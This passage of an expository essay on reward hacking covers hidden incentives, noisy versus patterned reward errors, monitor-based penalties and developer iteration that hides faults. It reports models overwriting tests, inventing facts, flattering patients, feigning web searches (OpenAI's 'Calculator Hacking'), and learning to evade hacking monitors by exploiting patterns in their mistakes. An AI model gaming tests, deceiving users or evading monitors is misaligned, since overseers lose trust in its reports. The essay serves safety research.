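The researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, makes the related claim that reward is not the optimization target. In the training methods he had in mind, reward is a number that changes the model's parameters, and the model need not want it or even represent it. Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognizing and grasping the litter. It strengthens thoughts about the button only if they contributed to the action.

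Turner's side also argues that selecting for something does not necessarily produce a creature that pursues it. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet people mostly want other things. Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the policy with the most reward, but they typically assume that the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, which would soon destroy a real robot.

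Critics reply that a model's lower loss is itself a good reason to expect training to find it. Doing the task and earning the reward sometimes require different actions, and a model that understands its situation and acts for the reward will then score higher than one that just does the task. Gradient descent should therefore favour the reward-seeking model unless something specific prevents it. Defenders answer that comparing two finished models doesn't show that training can get from one to the other. For example, if an agent never enters the part of a maze that holds the largest prize, the prize never changes its behaviour.

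That defence depends on what the agent samples, and it is weaker for language models. They have been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may sometimes act to get reward from the start, and training can then strengthen the tendency. The general dispute remains open. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question, notes that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would show when this is true.

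Even if Turner is right, developers get little protection from reward hacking, because a habit of overwriting tests doesn't require any desire for reward.

### An incentive that the inner learner ignored

Changing the search process can expose a gap even if the score stays the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this in experiments where a learner could do better by changing the data it would see later. For example, a news recommender could predict clicks more accurately by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

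Their terms distinguish ideas that people often lump together as "incentives". An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner that would learn the behaviour more often than by chance if given unlimited capacity and experience. Otherwise, it is hidden from that learner. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

The researchers built two simple tests. In the first, a learner predicts two numbers, each drawn from a bell curve centred on 0, so the best guess for both is 0. But guessing above 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but lowers the error later. The developers want honest predictions, so a learner that guesses high fails the test.

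The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | +0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current round's reward by 0.5 and lowers the next round's by 1. The agent is supposed to maximize only the current round's reward, so it passes the test if it defects rather than cooperating with its future self.

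Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, even though performance was measured the same way. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failure more common. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusual learner that happens to invest in later rounds, and the outer loop copies it.

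Krueger and colleagues identified two probable reasons why an outer loop can expose the incentive. It can judge a learner after several rounds, when the learner's earlier cooperation has raised its reward. It can also exploit the correlation between a learner's choices in successive rounds, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too and is receiving the benefit. The second reason would explain why population-based training exposed the incentive even when it compared learners after every round. A different outer loop, which adjusted the parameters to increase total reward over an interval, exposed the incentive only when the interval was longer than one round.

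The correlation can mislead a learner even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the reward for each action, learned to cooperate 80–90% of the time in three of five runs, although the researchers had set it to ignore future rewards. If each move followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so its estimate for cooperation can match or exceed its estimate for defection.

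To hide the incentive again, the researchers rotated learners through separate copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited the next learner. Failures returned close to their original level in both tests, though agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time when ten learners were rotated at the shortest interval.

They also tried a simulated news service, in which showing an article made readers more interested in its topic and drove away those who disliked it. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but also changed the readership and its interests faster. When compared at the same accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training above 60% and less at low accuracies. Rotating the learners did not work well here.

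These experiments show that testing a learner on its own may not reveal what it will do inside a larger selection process. But they used toy problems, and the researchers had built in the opportunity to change the data, so the experiments don't show how often real training would expose such an incentive.

### Typical solutions and worst solutions

A search can reach many models that score equally well, and some may be much more harmful than others. As Shlegeris argued, the risk then depends on how common the more harmful ones are. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence that gradient descent settles on typical solutions.

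They compared training with pure chance. Imagine setting a network's parameters at random, over and over, and keeping only the networks that get every training example right. If $P(f)$ is the chance that random parameters produce function $f$, and $P(S)$ is the chance that they fit the training set $S$, then each function that fits has probability

$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

among the networks kept. Actually finding such networks by chance would take far too long, so the researchers used a mathematical approximation that works well for wide networks. They also trained between 10,000 and a million networks in each experiment and counted how often each function appeared.

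One task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, with 10,000 training images and 100 test images. The researchers treated two networks as the same function if they labelled the test images identically, so there were about $10^{30}$ possible functions. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both random sampling and training. Each function's probabilities under the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.88% for training and 1.61% for random sampling. The researchers found broadly similar agreement for clothing images, film reviews and radar data, and with several variants of gradient descent.

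A saboteur choosing among these functions could pick one that got all 100 test images wrong. Training found accurate functions, mainly because far more parameter settings produce them than produce inaccurate ones. A "typical" function here has to mean one that many parameter settings produce, because if each function counted once, over half would get between 47 and 53 of the test images wrong.

*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) describes a similar effect. In idealized random sampling, each parameter setting $\omega$ has a probability proportional to $e^{-C(\omega)}$, where $C$ is the total loss on the training data. A region whose loss is higher by 5 is about 148 times less likely per unit of volume, but a sample is still more likely to land there if the region is more than 148 times as large. This helps explain why a random sample often does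 better on new data than the setting with the lowest loss. Gradient descent would match this sampling only if its random noise met special conditions.

These results are good evidence against treating gradient descent as an adversary, at least for small classification tasks. They are less informative about rare dangers, because two networks that agree on 100 test images can differ on others. The comparison could therefore miss a model that misbehaves only in response to an unusual trigger. Mingard and colleagues also couldn't measure how often training produces very inaccurate functions, because none appeared in their samples. They could only conjecture that training produces such functions as rarely as random sampling does.

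The experiments also didn't include reinforcement learning, and they compared only functions that fitted the training data perfectly. For the coding assistant, the equivalent is comparing only models that pass every test. If a model can pass every test only by overwriting tests, the comparison excludes honest models, however common they are among the possible parameter settings.

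## Experiments on random and patterned errors in the score

If training finds gaps and reinforces them, the kind of error in a score should matter more than the amount. A model can learn to exploit an error that follows a pattern, such as always accepting answers of a certain form, but not one that occurs at random. A score with patterned errors should therefore fail worse than an equally accurate score with random errors. Several research groups have tested this by deliberately adding errors to scores.

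### Why only a pattern can be learned

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty marking, set out the arithmetic for random errors. Suppose a marking program should give 1 to a correct answer and 0 to a wrong one, but it accepts a wrong answer with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects a correct one with probability $\rho^-$. If $r^*$ is the right mark and $\tilde r$ the mark the program gives, then

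$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\, r^*$$

With both error rates at 10%, correct answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Reinforcement learning compares answers to the same question, so the constant $\rho^+$ cancels out, leaving the difference between the two averages, $J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$, which is 0.8 here. As long as $J$ is positive, training should still favour correct answers, though more slowly. If the program flips half of all marks, $J$ is 0 and the marks contain no information. If $J$ is negative, training favours wrong answers.

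The program can still mark a wrong answer right by chance, and in best-of-$n$ selection that error can decide which answer wins. Training can't exploit such errors in the same way, because even if an update makes the wrong answer more likely, the program will mark it wrong nine times out of ten when the model gives it again.

Suppose instead that the errors follow a pattern. Half of the coding assistant's repairs work, and the marking program's only mistake is to accept broken repairs that include a long comment. If a fifth of the broken repairs include one, the program marks 90% of all repairs correctly, the same as the program with random errors. But a broken repair with a long comment now earns 1 every time. Training can make such comments more common until every repair has one. The program then accepts everything, its accuracy falls to 50%, and the model stops improving because all repairs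 get the same score.

### Faulty marking in an arithmetic task

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) compared random and patterned errors in a task where they could always check the true answer. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With correct marking, the models went from about 20% right to about 90% in 500 steps.

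The researchers then made the marking program randomly accept wrong answers, or reject correct ones, at rates of 20% and 50%. This mostly just slowed learning, although OLMo ended somewhat lower when the program rejected half of its correct answers. Patterned rejections had a similar effect. In an extreme version, the program rejected every answer written in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved.

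Patterned errors did much more damage than random ones. When the program accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin with that word and its accuracy levelled off at 64%, compared with 86% under correct marking. When the word was "python", the model began to write what looked like Python code, followed by a made-up output, and its accuracy fell below 1%.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference by what tends to accompany each word. For a word or phrase $t$, they take all the answers $S_t$ that contain it and average the advantages $A^*$ that those answers would have under correct marking:

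$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y \in S_t} A^*(y)$$

A phrase's conditional advantage is positive if answers containing the phrase tend to be better than the others. Accepting every answer that contained a common phrase with a positive conditional advantage made accuracy level off, because training stopped distinguishing right from wrong but did not favour wrong answers. Accuracy collapsed when the common phrase accompanied bad work. Rare phrases that accompanied good work could spread along with it and also cause a plateau, while rare phrases that accompanied bad work tended to disappear. "Rare" is relative here, since the researchers chose from phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of answers before training.

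A lower error rate could even make the results worse. One version of the program accepted near misses on either side of the right answer, and another accepted them on only one side. The second version accepted strictly fewer wrong answers but led to lower accuracy, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model towards consistently overestimating or underestimating.

Occasional correct marking helped. When the researchers used it once every ten steps, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the model kept the rewarded habit and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic.

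### Exceptions in both directions

Other studies in the review by Gupta and Joshi broadly support the prediction, with exceptions. In one, the marking program flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without the errors. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the marks were wrong, although $J$ was 0.4, a value at which the theory predicts only slower learning. In another study, which used a fixed amount of training and a penalty for drift, random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 percentage points.

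Training does not exploit every pattern, either. One study used incomplete programming tests that accepted some wrong programs. This raised the model's training reward by about eight points, but its accuracy on separate problems hardly changed, and the wrongly accepted programs did not become more common over 800 steps. A pattern becomes dangerous only if the model can produce it often enough for training to reinforce it. Egashira and colleagues similarly found that when the program rewarded a phrase only half the time, this was too seldom for training to exploit it.

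Random errors are also easier to correct for. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the marking program as a noisy channel with two fixed error rates and adjust the training updates to compensate. The adjustment improved training with both artificial and real marking errors. But in a later study covered by the review, one such correction failed when the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes, even though the researchers supplied the true error rates. The review found no test of these corrections on errors that a model could learn to exploit.

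Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used a version of Qwen, a single family of models. One version, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21 points on a mathematics test when its rewards were entirely random, compared with 29 points when they were correct. Researchers disagree about why random rewards helped. The model may have seen the test questions in pre-training, or the training method may have amplified useful habits it already had. Either way, when a Qwen model does well despite random errors in its rewards, something other than the rewards may explain part of the result.

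### Random and realistic mistakes in a hacking monitor

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) extended the comparison to reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, to answer without writing out any reasoning first. They used three tasks, each with a loophole, and did not prompt the model to use the loopholes or train it to do so beforehand.

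| Task | What earned reward | How the model hacked it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding problems | 3 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles | Replaced the tests with its own |
| Patients' medical questions | 1 for agreeing with a physician, or 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient | Agreed with patients' wrong guesses |
| Short biographies | Number of facts (counted double), share of facts that were true, and writing quality | Invented facts |

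The researchers ran each set-up ten times with different random seeds, which changed the order of the training data. Each step used 16 answers to each of 16 prompts. The coding and medical runs lasted 400 steps and the biography runs 200. In the coding task, they counted a run as hacking if more answers exploited the loophole than solved the problem, or if the model's answers broke down. All ten runs on the standard coding problems met this definition when nothing discouraged hacking.

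The researchers then added a monitor to detect hacking and subtracted 3 from the reward of any answer it flagged, so the monitor's mistakes became errors in the score. They used two kinds of monitor. One was a probe, a small classifier that read the model's internal activity, and the other was a judge, a much larger language model that read the finished answer. On sample answers before training, the probe was right 76% of the time and the judge 86%.

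For comparison, they made artificial monitors with accuracies of 90%, 70% and 50% by randomly flipping some of the true labels. In most runs with the realistic monitors, the model still hacked. The 70% and 90% artificial monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as realistic monitors of equal or higher accuracy, and the models trained with them solved problems honestly at least as well. Training against a detector can teach a model to evade it by exploiting patterns in its mistakes, but random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

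### What hacking was worth

The result for the 90% monitor also makes sense as a matter of expected reward. A successful hack earned 3.5 and got the penalty of 3 nine times out of ten:

$$3.5 - 0.9 \times 3 = 0.8$$

An honest attempt earned 0.5 for code that compiled. It succeeded about 35% of the time at the point where hacking usually took off, and the monitor wrongly penalized it one time in ten:

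$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 3 = 1.25$$

Trying to solve the problem therefore paid better, and training had reason to favour it. More generally, if honest attempts succeed with probability $p$ and the monitor is right with probability $a$, trying pays better when

$$p > 2(1 - a)$$

Honest attempts have a higher expected reward than hacking only if they succeed more than 20% of the time with a 90% accurate monitor, or more than 60% of the time with a 70% accurate one. The actual success rate was 35%, so with the 70% accurate monitor, the expected reward was 1.4 for hacking and 0.65 for an honest attempt. Expected reward therefore can't explain why this monitor did as well as realistic monitors with higher accuracy.

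Overall accuracy is also an imperfect basis for the comparison, because it combines missed hacks with false alarms. The artificial 90% monitor caught 90% of hacks, while the judge caught only 67% of those in the sample answers, so some of the monitor's advantage may come from catching more hacks.

Comparing the judge with the 70% monitor is more informative, because they caught hacks at nearly the same rate but the judge wrongly flagged only 3.5% of the other answers, against 30% for the monitor. By the same arithmetic, hacking was initially worth 1.48 under the judge and trying was worth 1.45. The judge therefore started with better incentives than the monitor, yet it did no better. A pattern in the judge's mistakes that the model learned to exploit during training would explain this, whereas the judge's error rates before training do not.

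Results for other judges also suggest that a judge's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well training will go. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 were each right about 85% of the time before training. After training, the model solved 12.7% of the test problems with Qwen3 as the judge and 19.4% with GLM 5.1. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training, although Wong and colleagues say they would need to test more judges to be sure. Reasoning before giving a verdict helped Qwen3 but made GLM 5.1 less accurate by the end of training.

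### Easier problems and better monitors

At the start of training, the model solved only 20% of the standard coding problems and 49% of an equally large set of easier problems that the researchers also made. Without a monitor, the model hacked in 60% of runs on the easier problems, compared with 100% on the standard ones, and it began hacking about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the runs on the easier problems hardly changed the results, so the easier problems did not merely delay the hacking.

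Even on easy problems, a hack earned as much as a perfect solution, so expected reward again can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that a hack gets a smaller advantage when honest answers to the same problem also pass.

The researchers used what they had learned on the coding task to improve the monitors for the other two tasks. They lowered the monitors' thresholds to catch more hacks and accepted more false alarms. They also replaced hard problems with easier ones and used a more capable judge. With the probe, they left flagged answers out of the update instead of penalizing them.

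In the medical task, the improved judge cut hacking by 23 percentage points compared with no monitor, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and answers were just as good. The improved probe did nearly as well, but answers were slightly worse. In the biography task, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, whereas the original judge had not reduced it at all. The improved probe cut it by only 9 points, and would have done slightly better without the easier data or without leaving answers out.

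Light or infrequent penalties failed to stop hacking, but when the researchers doubled the maximum penalty and scaled it to the probe's score, the model gave only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

Even a monitor with perfect labels could fail. When the researchers used the true labels to remove every hacked answer from the updates, the model still hacked in four of ten runs. They counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the updates and earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing replacing the tests.

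These experiments used one small model. The researchers knew every loophole in advance and could label each answer correctly, whereas developers usually don't know what to look for. The researchers also stress that no method completely removed hacking without affecting performance, and that monitoring can't replace designing the tasks carefully.

### Did the model plan any of this?

Deliberate scheming is unlikely to explain these results, because a model with only 4 billion parameters would have had to work out a strategy without writing anything down. Ordinary reinforcement is a simpler explanation, since each hack that escaped the penalty earned more reward than a failed attempt.

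The contrast between random and patterned errors shows that training can exploit a consistent error, but not whether the model represents the error and chooses to exploit it. A scheming model would also look for patterns and be unable to predict random flips, so it could produce the same contrast.

In the medical task, the model learned to agree with patients even though a correct answer would have earned twice as much reward. This looks more like a crude habit than a careful plan to maximize reward. But the model may often not have known the correct answer, and then agreeing was the best it could do.

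A model can also do some planning internally, without writing it down, and the experiment did not test for that. Larger models that reason in writing may behave differently. In a post on its alignment site, OpenAI reports that o3 and later models reasoned more about how a task was graded or rewarded over the course of some of their reinforcement learning. The results for Qwen3-4B are therefore good evidence that a model can exploit a score without scheming, but little evidence of how often larger models exploit scores deliberately.

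### A browser used as a calculator

Faulty rewards have also caused odd behaviour in publicly released models, including GPT-5.1, a model behind ChatGPT. In a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader, OpenAI explains that a training bug rewarded superficial use of a web tool. The model learned to use its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. OpenAI called this "Calculator Hacking" and found that it accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour at release.

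OpenAI noticed the problem through an evaluation whose questions all came from real conversations with the previous model, GPT-5, even though GPT-5 had not shown the habit. OpenAI classes the behaviour as deceptive because of how it appeared to users. The bug is enough to explain it, because the model was rewarded for using the tool whether or not it found anything.

### Goblins

The second case is stranger and better documented. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that its tone was too familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and found that ChatGPT was using "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often, which did not seem alarming at the time.

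The habit became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked at where the creatures appeared. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, including a playful one called Nerdy. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so its responses mentioned goblins nearly 80 times as often as other responses did. If the model had just picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

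OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets examined. OpenAI had not meant to reward the words, but using a creature in a metaphor was apparently a reliable way to sound playful.

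Training applied this reward only when the model was instructed to be Nerdy, yet mentions of goblins rose in nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI concludes that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. It also found the words in many of the sample answers that GPT-5.5 learned to imitate at another stage of training. Such answers can include earlier models' output, so a model can copy a habit that a reward encouraged in an earlier one. OpenAI found the same overuse of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in this data, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

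OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered mentions of the creatures out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. When staff tried that model in Codex, they immediately noticed that it often mentioned goblins, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress this.

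## Developer iteration as a second selection process

OpenAI removed the goblins because people had noticed them. A fault that nobody notices can pass from one version of a model to the next. When developers change the training, test the results and keep the version that scores best, they are running a second search for high scores. This search can find gaps in their test, much as training finds gaps in the reward.

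### Repairing faults and hiding them

Suppose a model has 100 faults, 50 of them conspicuous. In each round of testing, the developers have a 50% chance of noticing each conspicuous fault and a 1% chance of noticing each of the others, and they repair whatever they notice. After ten rounds, about 45 faults remain, nearly all of them inconspicuous. The model is much better than it was, but the developers have about a 62% chance of noticing none of the remaining faults in the next round.

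That happens even if every repair is genuine. Repairs can also hide faults, as Wentworth describes in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. A software executive pays programmers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. Programmers can do this by deleting the messages, so that the software fails silently. The dashboard improves, but customers have the same trouble as before and the company can no longer tell what to repair. Wentworth adds that selection pressure is enough to cause this, even if nobody hides anything on purpose. If a quarter of the repairs in the example above only made a fault inconspicuous, about 58 inconspicuous faults would remain after ten rounds, more than at the start.

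He applies this to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from people's ratings of a model's answers. Raters consistently miss some kinds of mistake, so training favours those mistakes over the ones they catch, even in a model with modest abilities. He thinks one of the most likely failures is that a company sees a problem in advance and trains the model until the problem is no longer easy to see.

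Iteration also helps little with questions nobody has thought to ask. In one of Wentworth's examples, a model designs a cheap fusion generator that works as promised, and its owner never asks whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Leaded petrol is a real example. It made engines run more smoothly, and only a large-scale test lasting decades would have revealed the harm.

Wentworth considers the objection that companies create incentives like the executive's all the time, and the world has survived. He answers that twentieth-century organizations lacked the means to wipe out humanity, so they could survive a disaster and discover their hidden problems afterward. That is a fair point, but he also calls training on human feedback uniquely bad because it makes problems less visible, which seems too strong. Any score that imperfectly measures what developers want can do the same, including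 a set of software tests. Wentworth also tends to treat iteration as either working or failing, when fields differ in how quickly and accurately they learn from mistakes. How well iteration works depends largely on how many repairs fix the fault and how many only hide it.

### Rejecting a model or training it to pass

The same test can be useful or nearly useless depending on how developers respond to a failure. Call a model aligned if it reliably does what its developers intend. Suppose that they have a long list of training ideas, that an idea chosen at random produces an aligned model 10% of the time, and that their test gives the right verdict on 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models, they can expect:

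| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 9 | 9 |
| Fail the test | 1 | 81 |

One policy is to discard any model that fails, train another from a new idea, and continue until one passes. Half of the models that pass are aligned:

$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.5$$

Since 18% of models pass, the developers have to train $1/0.18 \approx 5.6$ models on average to get one.

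Another policy is to build the test into training, with a penalty for failing it. Suppose that a small change to the parameters would let any misaligned model pass the test without becoming aligned. Gradient descent will then probably make that change, and nearly every model will pass. The share of aligned models will be about 10%, the same as with no test. This isn't guaranteed, because the penalty might also steer training towards an aligned model, but a share of 50% is unlikely.

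Under the first policy, the test only decides which finished models to keep, so a misaligned model passes only if the test happens to be wrong about it. Under the second, the test also influences how the models are trained, so training can produce misaligned models that the test wrongly passes. Similarly, if a driving examiner publishes the route in advance, a learner can pass by practising only those streets.

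### Patching the models that fail

Few developers would follow either policy exactly. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so a team whose model fails a test usually adjusts the training and tries again. The team chooses adjustments based on earlier results and often aims for the highest score it can get instead of stopping at a pass mark.

The following illustration, with invented numbers, lies between the two policies. The developers patch each misaligned model that fails. A share $f$ of these models is truly fixed, a share $h$ remains misaligned but now passes, and the rest fail again and go in the bin, along with the one aligned model that failed. Out of 100 models, $9 + 81f$ are then aligned and pass, while $9 + 81h$ are misaligned and pass, so

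$$P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{9 + 81f}{18 + 81(f + h)}$$

The last column of the table below covers the case where the developers have a second test that they have never used to choose a patch. This test is also right 90% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first.

| Truly fixed, $f$ | Only passes, $h$ | Models that pass, out of 100 | Share of these that are aligned | Share of these that pass the second test |
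|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 18 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 54 | 24% | 29% |
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 9% | 17% |

With $f = h = 0.2$, patching leaves a passing model as likely to be aligned as before, and the developers need to train only about two models to get one that passes. With $f = 0.05$ and $h = 0.4$, slightly more models pass, but only 24% of those are aligned. In this illustration, patching makes a passing model more likely to be aligned if more than half of the newly passing models are truly fixed, and less likely if fewer than half are.

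The developers can't tell from the first test which of these cases they are in. A team that compared the two patching methods by pass rate would choose the worse one, because 54 is more than 50, and might develop it further. If the team kept patching the remaining failures with the same method until every patched model passed, the aligned share would fall from 24% to about 18%. In this way, developer iteration selects for a gap even though each decision looks reasonable and no model has tried to deceive anyone.

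The second test does reveal the difference, since 50% of the models pass it in one case and 29% in the other. But it works only while its mistakes are independent of the patches. If the developers also start choosing patches by its results, or if the patches happen to exploit a weakness that both tests share, they can no longer use it to distinguish the two cases.

Developers could also estimate $f$ and $h$ directly by training some models with known faults, patching them, and checking whether the faults are really gone. This would measure how well a patching method works on planted faults, but naturally arising faults may differ, and developers may not know how to plant the faults that matter most.

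### Correlated ideas, rare successes and leaky tests

The 50% figure depends on the ideas succeeding or failing independently. Real ideas come from the same community and often differ only in a few settings, so they may well succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea works and a 90% chance that none does. Redrawing until a model passes would then produce an aligned model only 10% of the time, because if no idea works, a misaligned model eventually passes by luck.

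The number of failures before the first pass becomes important evidence here. If the first model passes, the odds that it is aligned are even. Each earlier failure divides those odds by nine:

$$\text{odds of alignment after } k \text{ failures and a pass} = \left(\tfrac{1}{9}\right)^k$$

A pass on the second attempt therefore means a 10% chance of alignment, and a pass on the third about 1%. If the attempts were independent, earlier failures would not change the chance of alignment. The truth is probably somewhere between these two cases, so developers who report that a model passed should also report how many models failed. Failures can also show which ideas to drop before anyone spends more money on them.

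Testing is also much less useful if aligned models are rare. If only 1% are aligned and an aligned model is twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Several such tests could together provide strong evidence if they were independent, but not if they shared a weakness.

A third objection is that the test may already have influenced training unintentionally. The training text may contain the test's questions or discussions of how a well-behaved model would answer. A reward for answers that sound honest overlaps with a test of whether answers are honest. No test is then completely held out, and the 90% accuracy may not apply to models trained in this way.

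Overlap can also help. In general,

$$\frac{P(\text{aligned} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{aligned})}{P(\text{misaligned})} \times \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{aligned})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{misaligned})}$$

Training on a test usually weakens it, which lowers the last fraction, but it may also produce more aligned models, which raises the one before it. Suppose that training on the test from an early stage makes half of all models aligned, and that 90% of the aligned models and 60% of the misaligned ones pass. Then 60% of the models that pass are aligned, compared with 50% from redrawing, and most models pass at the first attempt. Never training on a test is therefore too simple as a general rule, though it is a sensible precaution when the test is easy to get round and nobody can measure whether training on it has produced better models.

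### Luck in a fixed set of questions

Even a test without a gap can become misleading if developers use it too often, because some models will do better by luck on any finite set of questions. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the simplest case with a cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne. Anyone who tests enough colours will find one that appears linked. With 20 colours, no real link and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

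The problem gets worse when each result influences what the analyst tries next. This is adaptive overfitting, in which the analyst's choices come to fit the peculiarities of one test set. According to *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, the amount of data an analyst needs for questions fixed in advance grows only with the logarithm of their number. If the analyst chooses questions in response to earlier answers, the ordinary method of reporting averages on the same data can need an amount that grows in proportion to the number of questions.

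They demonstrated this with random data. They generated 10,000 training points and 10,000 test points, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, so no method could predict the labels more than 50% of the time. They then chose attributes that were correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a simple classifier. With 500 attributes, the classifier appeared to be over 63% accurate on both sets, but it did no better than chance on fresh data.

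Tiny coincidences can add up to such a large error. If each of 500 independent attributes has a chance correlation of 0.015 with the labels in the test set, combining them gives an apparent accuracy of

$$\Phi(0.015 \times \sqrt{500}) \approx 63\%$$

where $\Phi$ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. A marking program that flips marks at random each time gives training nothing to exploit. But luck in a fixed test set is the same every time, so a search can exploit it like any other pattern.

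Dwork and colleagues propose a remedy called Thresholdout. The analyst has unrestricted access to the training data but can query the test set only through a program. For each query, the program compares the average on the training data with the average on the test set. If they roughly agree, it returns only the training figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the test set. If they disagree, it returns the test figure with random noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it returns no more results. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the test set, provided that few of them reveal overfitting. In the noise experiment, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting to the test set. When the researchers made 20 attributes informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

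Thresholdout protects against scores that are high by chance, but not against flaws in how the work is scored. If the assistant gets full marks on every project by overwriting the tests, its training and holdout scores will match, and Thresholdout will return a perfect score.

### Image benchmarks after years of reuse

Image classification research provides a natural test of this worry. For years, researchers compared new methods on the same public test sets and kept the ones that scored well. If much of the improvement had come from luck, the leading models should have lost their lead on new images.

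*Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) describes such a check on CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small images. The researchers built a new test set that resembled the original as closely as possible. Models were less accurate on the new set, but the researchers found no sign of adaptive overfitting. The best models led older ones by more on the new images than on the original ones. The researchers attribute the drop in accuracy to small differences between the two sets of images.

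*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht et al., 2019) extended the comparison to ImageNet, a much larger collection. CIFAR-10 models did not overfit more than ImageNet models, even though researchers had probably tuned them more heavily because CIFAR-10 experiments take little compute. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) notes that, for many models, accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test can be predicted as a linear function of accuracy on the old one. The ranking of models therefore held up well, although their old scores overstated their accuracy on the new images.

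A large test set leaves limited room for luck. If $m$ models are fixed in advance and each answers the same $n$ questions, the chance that any model's score exceeds its true accuracy by more than $\tau$ is at most

$$m\, e^{-2\tau^2 n}$$

For 1,000 models and 10,000 questions, there is at most a 1% chance that any score is more than 2.4 percentage points too high. Adaptive choices can produce larger errors, as the noise experiment shows, but that experiment checked thousands of attributes individually against the test set. A researcher who sees one overall score per model learns much less about the test's peculiarities.

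These results are good evidence that reusing a test need not ruin it. But in image classification the score is close to the intended goal, since people mostly want the classifier to give the right label. The gap between score and goal may be much larger for a test of whether an assistant is honest or helpful, and new questions of the same kind won't reveal it.

### An update that users liked

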